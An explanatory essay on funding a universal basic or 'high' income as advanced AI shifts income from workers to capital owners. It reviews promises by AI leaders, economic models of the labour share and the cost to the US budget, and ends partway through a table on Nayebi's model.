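# Sharing the Gains from Advanced AI: Universal Basic Income, High Income and the Missing Plan

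## What has been promised, and what a plan would have to contain

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, without a means test or a duty to work. Campaigners argued for one long before computers, mostly as a remedy for poverty. Since the mid-2010s, people who build artificial intelligence have also supported the idea. They expect their systems to do much of the work that now earns people a living, and they say that everyone will share in the wealth. Some speak of cash, and others of part-ownership of the AI companies.

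Elon Musk, whose companies make the chatbot Grok and the robot Optimus, promises a "universal high income". The Washington Times (2026) reported that in April he called for the federal government to send out the cheques. *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income* (Gioino, 2026) reported that in December he forecast a "universal epic income" within five to ten years.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, used to favour cash payments. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he said fixed payments alone would not be enough. He now wants citizens to own a stake in AI.

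Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour on a large scale, "a significant fraction of the labor force" will probably need long-term income support. He names a UBI as one way to provide it.

So Musk offers a forecast with a date, Altman a preferred instrument, and Amodei a contingency.

### The terms

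All three have in mind something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the work that people do. Definitions differ on whether this includes physical work. Knight counts only cognitive abilities, while Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, written for the research group Epoch AI, include full robotics. If AGI has only cognitive abilities, electricians and nurses might keep their market wage for years after accountants have lost theirs, whereas hardly anyone's wage would be safe if it also includes full robotics.

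National income divides into a labour share, which goes to workers as wages and benefits, and a capital share, which goes to owners as profits, interest and rent. If the labour share is 60%, $60 of every $100 of income goes to people for their work. Trammell and Ho worry that AGI could sharply raise the capital share even if many well-paid jobs survive, and that people who enter the transition with little savings would have nothing to live on by the end of it.

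The usual definition of basic income, from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), the international association of its supporters, is a periodic, unconditional cash payment to every individual. This excludes one-time grants, food vouchers and, because the payment goes to individuals, benefits that shrink when a spouse finds work.

It is less clear how a universal high income differs from a UBI. Gioino notes that Musk gave no explanation when he drew the contrast in 2023. Trammell and Ho suggest that it is the same policy in a much richer economy. The United States produces roughly $90,000 a year per person, so a UBI worth a tenth of output would pay about $9,000. If output per person grew tenfold, the same tenth would pay $90,000. On this reading, the income is high only because output is forecast to grow, so less growth would mean smaller payments.

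Governments could also give people something other than cash. Under universal basic services, the state provides everyone with free necessities, including food and housing, which even the Nordic welfare states do not do. Universal basic capital gives each person income-earning assets, such as shares, so that they can live off the dividends. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that the state owns. Alaska's fund sends residents a yearly dividend, while Norway's helps pay for public services, so Trammell and Ho place Norway's closer to universal basic services. They rank the cash and ownership schemes by how much control over the capital each gives citizens, with UBI lowest, a sovereign wealth fund next and individual holdings highest.

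Arguments about cost often go wrong because one side quotes the gross cost and the other the net. Gross cost is the total the government pays out. Net cost is what the scheme adds to the public bill after subtracting the tax that recipients pay back and the benefits that the payment replaces. Suppose a country of ten adults pays each of them $10,000. The gross cost is $100,000. If the four richest hand all of theirs back in higher tax, and two of the poorest lose $4,000 each in older benefits, the net cost is $52,000.

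Economic rent is profit above what was needed to attract an investment. If a company would have built a data centre for a 10% return and earns 40%, the extra 30 percentage points are rent. In principle, a government can tax that rent without discouraging the investment, which is why it matters to anyone hoping to fund a universal income from AI profits.

### Cash payments before AI

In 1797 Thomas Paine proposed taxing inheritances to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50, as compensation for their lost share in the land. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) the economist Milton Friedman suggested a negative income tax, under which the tax office pays a household part of the gap between its income and a set threshold. With a threshold of $20,000 and a rate of one half, a family with no earnings would get $10,000 and a family earning $10,000 would get $5,000. Between 1968 and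 1982 the US government tested such payments on several thousand families in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, rural Iowa and North Carolina, Gary in Indiana, and Seattle and Denver, chiefly to learn how much less people would work. Richard Nixon's Family Assistance Plan, which would have guaranteed a family of four $1,600 a year, passed the House of Representatives in 1970 but failed in the Senate.

Automation hardly figured in any of this. In 1964 a committee of academics and activists did write to President Johnson that computers were breaking the link between jobs and income, and asked for an adequate income as a right, but the letter had little effect on policy. Automation became the leading public argument for a basic income only between about 2016, when Musk began predicting one because of automation, and the Democratic primaries of 2020, when the entrepreneur Andrew Yang campaigned for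 $1,000 a month for every adult, arguing that machines were taking jobs.

Some of the older advocates were uneasy with the automation argument. In BIEN's *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income* (2026), one of them recalls thinking that Yang had used it too early, and holds that it distracts from the real justification, which is that an income floor lets people flourish in booms and slumps alike. The two arguments also lead to different policies. A payment against poverty can start now, at a modest level, funded by existing taxes, while a payment to replace wages has to be far larger, and its supporters usually expect to fund it from wealth that does not exist yet. Paine, Nixon and Yang had to name a sum because they wanted payments to start at once, but a promise about the 2030s can be made without one.

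### Five questions

A plan to fulfil such a promise would have to specify when payments start, how much each person gets, who pays, how the money reaches people, and what prevents a later government or company from cancelling the payments. These requirements are demanding, but ordinary programmes meet them. US Social Security, the federal pension scheme, meets all of them and pays around 70 million people.

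A plan would have to say **when** payments start, because rent is due every month and somebody who loses a job in 2027 cannot live on an income forecast for 2033. Under US Social Security, workers qualify after about ten years of contributions and can draw a pension from the age of 62, or a full one at 67 if they were born in 1960 or later, so they can plan their lives around it. A plan can also name an event instead of a date. Anthropic (2026) ties the measures in its economic policy framework to unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks. It acknowledges that this trigger could miss people who keep their jobs while their pay erodes, so it also wants governments to watch wages and the labour share.

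A plan would have to say **how much** it pays. Without an amount, nobody can work out the cost or tell whether a payment would replace a wage or only top it up. Social Security sets each pension by a formula in law. For people who turn 62 in 2026, it replaces 90% of the first $1,286 of average monthly earnings, 32% of the next slice up to $7,749, and 15% above that. The average retired worker gets about $2,070 a month. The rule for raising the amount matters almost as much. Social Security pensions follow wages until a worker turns 62 and consumer prices after that. If output soared while wages stood still, a pension under those rules would buy as much as before, but its recipients would fall further and further behind the owners of capital.

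**Who pays.** A plan needs a source of money, because extra output belongs to whoever owns the machines until a tax or a public shareholding moves some of it. When the podcaster Tim Pool asked Musk in December where the average person would get the buying power, Musk replied that people could rent robots and live on the margin. That addressed customers' costs but did not explain the federal cheques. For Social Security, employers and employees each contribute 6.2% of wages, up to a ceiling of $184,500 in 2026. But a tax on wages raises less as the labour share falls, so the country's largest income programme would lose revenue in the situation that worries Amodei.

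**Through what channel.** The Social Security Administration keeps a lifetime record of earnings under each worker's number and pays almost all beneficiaries by bank transfer. The pandemic showed that delivery has to be planned in advance. Anthropic writes that many American states ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems that buckled under the claims, took months to set up emergency extensions, and paid out billions of dollars improperly. This happened even though the money and the law were in place. The gap in delivery is wider outside rich countries, since only 52% of the world's population has any social protection.

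Social Security is protected from cancellation more by politics than by law. Congress does not vote on pensions each year, because the law authorises them permanently. Franklin Roosevelt also insisted on a payroll contribution so that workers would regard the pension as theirs and no politician could scrap it. But in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) the Supreme Court let the government stop the pension of a deported former Communist, ruling that contributions do not create a property right, and in 1983 Congress raised the retirement age for younger workers. Still, no Congress has abolished the programme in ninety years. A payment that replaced wages would need at least as much protection, because its recipients would have no job to fall back on and could not threaten to strike. Whether voters alone could defend it is one of the harder problems in the subject.

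### Is it too early for a plan?

Critics of the AI companies say that their leaders have promised an income without addressing the questions it raises. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, calls the company's April 2026 proposals marketing copy presented as policy and criticizes the "vague mechanisms" of its Public Wealth Fund, which would hold AI-related assets for citizens. OpenAI's text partly supports this. In the passage reproduced in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to seed the fund, and so who pays. Scott Santens, a basic income campaigner, complains in *I Just Launched the AI Pledge for Humanity* that the people who keep talking about the idea make no specific commitments to it.

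The charge does not fit every proposal. Altman's earlier "American Equity Fund", as the economist Noreena Hertz describes it, would have taxed large companies and private land at 2.5% a year and paid each adult a dividend, which covers who pays and partly covers how much. Robert Reich, the former US labour secretary whom Knight quotes, thinks there are plenty of ways to redistribute the gains but that the political will is missing.

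Others think a detailed plan would be premature. Ryan Bourne, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, grants in *Debatable* (2026) that AI already displaces some tasks and reduces entry-level hiring in some industries. But he thinks it is fruitless to debate a large entitlement that the country cannot afford as a cure for a collapse in jobs that nobody has yet seen. Economists who don't share his objection to big government are also uncertain. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) expect major changes but call their nature, timing and size highly uncertain, and they work through a set of scenarios instead of a single forecast. The models that Anthropic cites range from modest growth to a doubling of output alongside a collapse in wages, and no single payment suits both extremes.

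The companies take a similar line. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and Anthropic lists candidate taxes and payments for its worst case but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" there. Anthropic also has a better reason for caution than ignorance. Some measures that help in a short slump, such as subsidies for keeping workers on, could do harm in a lasting one by tying income more tightly to employment when society needed to loosen that tie.

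Uncertainty about the future size of the economy, however, affects some of the five questions much more than others. Nobody can sensibly fix the monthly amount or the tax rate for an economy that may be twice or ten times as large. But governments can set the payment system, the legal protection and the event that starts the payments in advance, as they already do in rules for emergencies they cannot foresee. Since 1970 the US Extended Benefits programme has lengthened unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment rises past set levels. Anthropic points out that its triggers can fire late and unevenly, but that is a reason to write better ones. Setting up a programme also takes time. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, during the Depression, and the first monthly pension went out in January 1940.

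The two sides disagree most about how much harm waiting would do. If Bourne is right, it would do little, since a payment meant for mass unemployment has no use unless that unemployment happens. Hertz believes delay could decide the outcome, because by the time a serious scheme arrives, the gains will have turned into concentrated shareholdings and family fortunes, and established owners rarely volunteer to dilute their holdings. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument for individual investment accounts, which it wants governments to open before any disruption is visible, so that the money has years to compound. Hertz's argument depends on income shifting from workers to owners faster than legislatures can act.

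## How AI could move income from workers to owners

For most of the industrial era, wages in rich countries have grown roughly in step with output, even though employers kept automating more kinds of work. The usual explanation is that capital, meaning everything productive apart from people's work, such as tools, buildings, machines and software, needs workers to use it. A carpenter gains little from a third hammer. So as owners accumulate capital, each extra unit earns less, while the workers who can use it become scarce and employers bid up their pay. Economists call labour and capital gross complements when this effect is so strong that adding capital shrinks the share of income going to its owners.

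In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compare owners of capital to families who own all the wells in a desert. A family that digs a new well gets richer. But if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls faster than the quantity grows, and together the families earn less than they did at the start. Trammell and Patel think capital has mostly followed this pattern. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Inventors have also aimed mainly to save labour, which would be odd if machines were the scarce input.

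### The elasticity of substitution

The number that matters is the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how far firms change their mix of machines and people when relative prices change. If wages rise by 10% compared with the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. If they manage only 5% more, σ is 0.5. The standard production function that holds σ constant is:

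Y = A · [a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of technology and a is the weight on capital. If each unit of an input is paid what the last unit adds to output, the ratio of owners' income to wages is a/(1 − a) times (K/L)^ρ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so more capital per worker shrinks the owners' share. When σ is above 1, economists call the two inputs gross substitutes, and more capital per worker raises the owners' share. When σ is exactly 1, more capital per worker leaves the shares unchanged.

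Take an economy with an output of 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40, and double the capital while the number of workers stays the same:

| σ | Output | Wages | Owners' income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125 | 94 | 31 | 75% |
| 1 | 132 | 79 | 53 | 60% |
| 2 | 136 | 70 | 66 | 51% |
| Infinite | 140 | 60 | 80 | 43% |

When σ is 0.5, doubling the number of machines lowers their owners' income. When σ is 2, the owners take most of the gain, but wages still rise. Even if machines can perfectly replace people, adding more of them leaves wages unchanged in this formula. Wages fall only if the technology itself changes so that machines take over tasks that used to need people.

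Total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share. Suppose GDP doubles from 100 to 200. If the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, total wages rise from 60 to 90 and owners' income rises from 40 to 110. If the share falls to 20%, total wages drop to 40, a third less than before, and owners receive 160. Total wages stay the same if the share falls to 30%. With faster growth, the break-even share is lower. If GDP grew tenfold, a 20% share would give total wages of 200, more than three times the original amount. A forecast of the labour share is therefore of little use for predicting living standards without a forecast of growth.

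### An economy that no longer needs workers

Trammell and Patel expect AI and robotics eventually to raise σ above 1. Once a robot factory can run and copy itself without people, its owners can keep adding robots without needing more workers to operate them. The return on each robot therefore stays high, and the owners' share of income climbs towards 100%.

The effect on people depends on who owns the robots. The essay reports that the richest 1% of American households hold 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half hold 1%. Much of the poorer half's wealth is in houses, which factories don't use. The rich also tend to save more and get better returns, partly because small savers can't buy into fast-growing private firms. In the past, the capital that built up raised wages and so reduced some of the inequality, but under full automation it would not. Even if everybody saved at the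 same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 if one person gets everything, might settle around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

This conclusion rests on strong assumptions. Machines must be able to make every good or service, or a substitute that buyers accept. Governments must do little to redistribute, property rights must survive the upheaval, and people must keep owning the machines. One commenter on the essay doubted the last assumption, arguing that AI systems would understand new kinds of capital better than any human investor. Trammell and Patel do not say when this would happen. In January 2026 they added that their argument concerns shares of income, not poverty, and that absolute wages in such a world might be very high. They propose a progressive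 tax on capital, coordinated worldwide.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that the owners' share may rise a good deal but disputes that labour's share will fall to zero. He argues that this would happen only if machines replaced people perfectly in every task, or if capital grew without limit. For capital to grow without limit, its return must always exceed what savers demand for waiting, perhaps 3% to 5% a year, plus the cost of replacing what wears out. Fast progress raises that replacement cost, since each new generation of chips makes the last one obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, against the 5% to 10% that economists used to assume for capital in general. On those figures, an investor would need a gross return of about 34% before buying another chip. Capital could then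 stop accumulating when the owners' share reached 60% or 70%.

Albrecht is right that the owners' share can rise without reaching 100%. But a share of 70% would already be a drastic change for people who live on wages, because it would leave labour with 30%, the level at which workers gain nothing from a doubling of GDP.

Much of the theory agrees that the danger to workers' share of income begins when AI can broadly replace human thinking. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the human share falls towards zero only in that case. If AI always needs some human thinking beside it, AI's share of income rises at first and then falls back, because people remain the bottleneck, even if machines fully automate a fraction of the essential tasks. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a survey of the field, concludes that fully automating production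 would raise growth dramatically and lower the labour share, but that wages could rise or fall.

### How wages could collapse while output soars

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a path by which wages fall. It breaks all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a frontier that rises as computing improves. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so the economy needs some of each.

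In this model, early automation raises wages. Machines make the tasks they take over cheap and plentiful, so the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck and pay more. But displaced workers crowd into a shrinking set of human-only tasks, and past some point there are too few machines to do all the tasks they could do. People then do the rest, and employers pay them no more than it costs to rent a machine for the same job.

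In the model, labour stops being scarce when the automatable share of tasks exceeds K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour. The simulated economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker and 61% of tasks automatable. If the capital stock never grew, the turning point would come at 4.6/5.6, or 82% of tasks, well before full automation. The wage, in the model's units, falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, a drop of nearly two-thirds. Investment raises the turning point, so Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

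They simulate four versions of the race. In business as usual, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both rise at about the pace of the past century. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years end, while output growth settles at 18% a year. In the aggressive version, machines can do everything within five years, and wages collapse after about three. In the fourth, AI automates a large block of work quickly but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse there too, but they start growing again around year nine, once investment has caught up, so workers would need support for years but not permanently.

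The result depends on other assumptions. Automation is the only kind of technical progress in these simulations, and letting AI speed up research as well raises the returns to everyone, including workers. By contrast, if owners of a scarce, fixed resource take 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Korinek and Suh also find that choosing to keep enough jobs for humans, such as those of judges and priests, can preserve wage growth after machines are technically able to do everything.

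### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek later worked with Anthropic on *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models the years up to 2030. It divides American workers into two groups. About 62% are knowledge workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs, where AI can help with a task or take it over. In the model, AI does not affect the work of everyone else, from electricians to care assistants. Knowledge workers who lose their jobs need time to find other work. The three scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it and how often it replaces a person. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to them.

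| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Knowledge workers' wage | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
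| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, output is about a third larger than it would have been without AI, but the labour share is about a quarter smaller. Total labour income is therefore almost unchanged, and owners receive almost all of the extra output, which raises their income by 81%. Knowledge workers' total pay falls by nearly as much as other workers' total pay rises.

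Average pay rises here but collapses in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, mainly because Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Builders and nurses' aides therefore stay scarce, and their pay soars. If machines could do their jobs too, that support for average pay would disappear.

The results also depend heavily on two other assumptions. The first is how readily investors supply new capital when its return rises. In the central case, a 1% rise in the rental price of capital leads them to supply 3% more. If they supply only 1% more, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2% below its no-AI path instead of 9.7% above it. The second is how quickly wages adjust. If wages are fully flexible, knowledge workers' pay falls 42% and few of them are unemployed. If wages are very rigid, their pay holds up but 24% of them are unemployed.

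Korinek and colleagues also ask whether the winners could compensate the losers. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore knowledge workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. But under other settings they consider, where AI is only moderately productive, replaces people nearly everywhere and the supply of capital grows slowly, the transfer would take 84% of the gains, leaving little new wealth to fund a universal income.

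The model also omits recessions, shortfalls in consumer demand, policy responses and what happens to individual workers. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that economists who read a draft disagreed about its range of scenarios. Some thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible.

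### Reasons to expect a smaller shift

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks in the United States and, drawing on a study of computer vision, that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years. That is 4.6% of all tasks. With average cost savings of about 14% on each, total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) would rise by at most 0.66% in a decade, which could hardly change the labour share.

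Acemoglu's estimate already looks low. Korinek and colleagues use the same method, multiplying the share of tasks by the saving on each. For mid-2026 they assume that AI reaches 14% of the economy's tasks, that people use it for about a tenth of the work on those tasks, and that it cuts the cost of that work by a quarter to a third. Those inputs imply a gain of between 0.25% and 0.4% since 2024, which is around half of Acemoglu's ten-year maximum in about two years. Even in the modest scenario, the gain passes his maximum by 2030. His estimate still gives a fair idea of how small the measured effects have been so far, but it was a poor upper limit.

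In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where buyers value a product partly because a person made or delivered it. His main examples are teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality, and the sector already employs nearly 50 million people in the United States. His argument would apply even if AI were highly capable. He compares the shift to what happened when farming became productive: Americans spent the savings on things other than food, and the share of the workforce on farms fell from 40% in 1900 to under 2%. In an experiment he describes, people bidding for art prints valued a human-made print 44% more if it was the only copy, compared with 21% more for a print made with AI.

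Trammell replied under the essay that this leaves out new inventions. Richer people have bought more human performance than poorer people since the Dark Ages, and societies have since grown hundreds of times richer. Yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero, presumably because engineers kept inventing other things to buy. Imas answered, in a June 2026 conversation with Patel, that the performer is the wrong comparison. He prefers the example of a doctor who leaves the paperwork to machines and whose patients pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a person. He also said that nobody has data on how much extra they would pay.

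How workers fare depends on that missing number. Patients might insist on a human for only ten minutes of an otherwise automated service, and the doctor would then earn a fee for only those ten minutes. Imas claims only that labour will keep a substantial share of total income, and he allows that the share may fall. He gives good reasons to think that jobs will survive AGI, but they don't show that pay will keep up with output.

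### The evidence at the end of 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America (2026), in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. That is close to the 3.8% that Korinek and colleagues treat as normal. Hiring has stalled, but companies are not laying off large numbers of workers because of AI. Fortune (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that the bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss each month. The count depends on what companies choose to tell the public, so it could be too high or too low. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than it would have on its earlier trend.

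The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of records from the payroll company ADP, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. If firms stopped hiring beginners, this pattern would appear with few layoffs and little change in national unemployment. Korinek and colleagues note that the evidence on starting pay in exposed jobs is mixed, and higher interest rates after 2022 also reduced hiring at technology firms.

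The labour share is harder to interpret. Trammell and Patel put capital's share of income at up to 44% in US business outside farming, which leaves labour with as little as 56%, a low share by historical standards. They add that capital's share is lower and has changed less over time across the whole economy. Labour's share began falling decades before chatbots, so AI cannot explain most of the decline. Imas cites research suggesting that some or all of it comes from changes in accounting.

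These figures support the modest reading so far, but they do not count against the extreme one, because all three of Anthropic's scenarios start from the same conditions in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. In the extreme scenario, most of the 15-point fall in the labour share happens in 2028 and 2029.

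## What a basic or high income would cost, and whether money could be issued to pay for it

The United States has about 265 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month, the amount Andrew Yang proposed in 2020, would cost 265 million × $12,000 = $3.18 trillion a year. The federal government collected $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026), so the payments would equal 59% of its revenue. That revenue was 16.7% of GDP, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026). This implies a GDP of about $32.3 trillion, of which the payments would be 9.8%. They would cost nearly twice as much as Social Security, the largest federal programme, which cost almost $1.7 trillion according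 to Harring (2026), in *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026*.

Congress could not borrow this much for long. An extra $3.18 trillion would raise the deficit to $5.2 trillion, or 16% of GDP, nearly double the deficit in the pandemic year 2021. The government already spends about $1.1 trillion a year on interest, more than triple what it paid annually between 2018 and 2021. At an interest rate of 5%, borrowing to fund each year's income payments would add about $160 billion to the interest bill of every later year.

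### The net cost

The net cost depends on how Congress raises the money. Suppose it funds the payments with a new 15% tax on all income. Suppose also that adults' income before government benefits averages $80,000, or $21.2 trillion in total, and is split between rich and poor roughly as household income is now. Each row of the table represents 53 million adults.

| Fifth of adults | Average income | New tax | Payment minus new tax |
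|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | $12,000 | $1,800 | +$10,200 |
| Second | $32,000 | $4,800 | +$7,200 |
| Middle | $56,000 | $8,400 | +$3,600 |
| Fourth | $88,000 | $13,200 | −$1,200 |
| Richest | $212,000 | $31,800 | −$19,800 |

The tax raises the full $3.18 trillion, but most of that goes back to the people who paid it. The poorest three groups gain $1.11 trillion in total, and the richest two lose the same amount. The net cost is therefore 3.4% of GDP, about a third of the gross cost.

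Opponents who quote the gross cost are still partly right. Everyone faces the 15% rate, including those who come out ahead, so a worker in the middle group keeps 15 cents less of each extra dollar earned. The current income tax also covers much less than $21.2 trillion of income, so the rate would have to be higher unless Congress removed exemptions.

Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has campaigned for a basic income for decades, gives a lower figure. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026), he reports a study he did with the economist Jack Rossbach, which found that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty would cost 2.67% of GDP, down from over 9% half a century ago. This must be a net cost, because 2.67% of GDP shared equally would give each adult only about $3,250 a year. Even so, it shows that the present economy could afford a modest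 basic income.

### Replacing existing benefits

Some proposals would fund the payments by abolishing other programmes, as the political scientist Charles Murray suggested in 2006. The Joint Economic Committee's *June 2026 Fiscal Update* (2026) puts the cost of Social Security at about $1.7 trillion; Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, at almost $1.1 trillion; and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, at about $0.7 trillion. On paper, abolishing all three would save about $3.5 trillion, slightly more than the payments would cost.

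But a retired worker on the average pension of $2,070 a month would lose half of it and have to buy health insurance with the rest. Americans spent an average of $14,775 each on healthcare in 2024, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*. That is more than the $12,000, and older people need far more care than the average. Money would flow from the old, the sick and the poor to healthy adults of working age.

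A milder version would count the first $1,000 of each monthly pension as the basic income. With about 70 million people on Social Security, this would save up to $0.84 trillion a year, though somewhat less in practice because some recipients are children and some pensions are below $1,000. The tax needed would drop from 15% to about 11%. Most of the saving would come from pensioners, the group most likely to vote, who would get nothing extra from the scheme but would pay the new tax on any other income.

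### The cost of a high income

Musk has not said how much a universal high income would pay. Take $70,000 a year, a little above what a typical full-time American worker earns. The gross cost for 265 million adults would be $18.6 trillion, which is 57% of GDP and more than three times federal revenue. So a high income has to wait for a larger economy, and a simple formula gives the size:

Y = N × b / t

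Y is the GDP needed, N is the number of adults, b is the payment and t is the extra share of GDP that the government taxes. Paying 265 million adults $70,000 each with t at 25% would require a GDP of about $74 trillion in today's prices, 2.3 times its present size. The table shows how long GDP would take to grow that much, assuming the number of adults stays the same.

| Extra share of GDP taxed | GDP needed | Years at 2% growth | Years at 4.3% | Years at 15% |
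|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $186 trillion | 88 | 42 | 13 |
| 25% | $74 trillion | 42 | 20 | 6 |
| 40% | $46 trillion | 18 | 9 | 3 |

At 2% growth, someone who is 25 now would first receive the payment at 67, the age for a full Social Security pension. The middle rate matches the economy's growth rate in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The second-quarter rate was 2.2%. The fast case, which resembles Anthropic's extreme scenario, assumes a pace that no large economy has kept up for six years.

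Congress would have to levy the tax whatever the growth rate. Collecting 25% of GDP on top of the 16.7% that the federal government collects now would bring federal revenue to about 42% of GDP, before state and local taxes. If Congress imposed the tax today, it could pay every adult about $30,500 a year. Growth would multiply this sum by 2.3, but the main change needed to get from the present system to a high income is a higher tax rate.

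The net cost of a high income depends on who still has other income. If income remained as unequal as in the first table, recipients would pay back about two-thirds of the $18.6 trillion in tax, and the net cost would be around 9% of the larger GDP. But supporters of a high income expect most people to lose their wages. If only the richest fifth had any income besides the payment, only they would pay anything back, and the net cost would rise to 20% of GDP. Advocates of a modest basic income are right to insist on net figures, but those figures assume that recipients still earn wages, so they are much less reassuring if mass unemployment is expected.

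An income of $70,000 would make it easier to replace existing benefits, because it is almost three times the average pension. The payment could replace all of Social Security without making the typical retiree poorer. That would save $1.7 trillion at today's prices, about 9% of the gross cost.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* warns that a payment fixed in dollars would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy and suggests tying it to GDP. If GDP grew to $74 trillion and the payment stayed at $1,000 a month, its cost would drop from 9.8% of GDP to 4.3%. A payment tied to GDP would by then be worth about $27,600 a year, compared with $12,000 for the fixed payment.

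### How capable AI would have to be

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Nayebi asks how productive AI would have to become before the public share of its profits could fund a basic income of about 11% of GDP. That is what $12,000 per adult would cost, measured against 2024 GDP.

In Nayebi's model, machines can do 42% of the economy's tasks. AI makes them better at those tasks but cannot take over others, and no new jobs appear. The remaining tasks become the bottleneck, as in Korinek and Suh's model. Governments capture 14.5% of the profit from automation, roughly the effective federal tax rate on US companies, and running the AI systems uses up 60% of the income they bring in. Nayebi takes the 60% figure from outside estimates of OpenAI's costs and calls it highly uncertain.

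He measures AI capability as a multiple of the productivity of existing automation on the same tasks. Under these assumptions, the multiple must reach about 5.6 to fund the full payment. It ranges from 4.8 to 7.6 when he varies running costs, and from 4.9 to 6.4 when he varies how easily automated goods can replace other goods. A smaller payment of 5% of GDP would need a multiple of 3.3. If governments captured a third of the profit, the multiple for the full payment would fall to 3.2. Each doubling of the public share cuts the required multiple by a bit more than a third, so the first increases in the share lower it most.

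These numbers are inconsistent. Under the same assumptions, 40 cents of each dollar of automation income remain after running costs, and a government that takes 14.5% of that gets 5.8 cents. For the government to collect 11% of GDP at this rate, the owners of machines and software would have to receive 190% of GDP, which is impossible.

| Share of profit captured | AI capability needed, in Nayebi's model | Owners' income needed, as a share of GDP |
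|---|---|---|
| 14.5% (United States) | 5.6 | 190% |
| 22% (Norway's business tax rate) | 4.2 | 125% |
| 29.7% (Japan's rate for large firms) | 3.5 | 93% |
| 33% | 3.2 | 83% |

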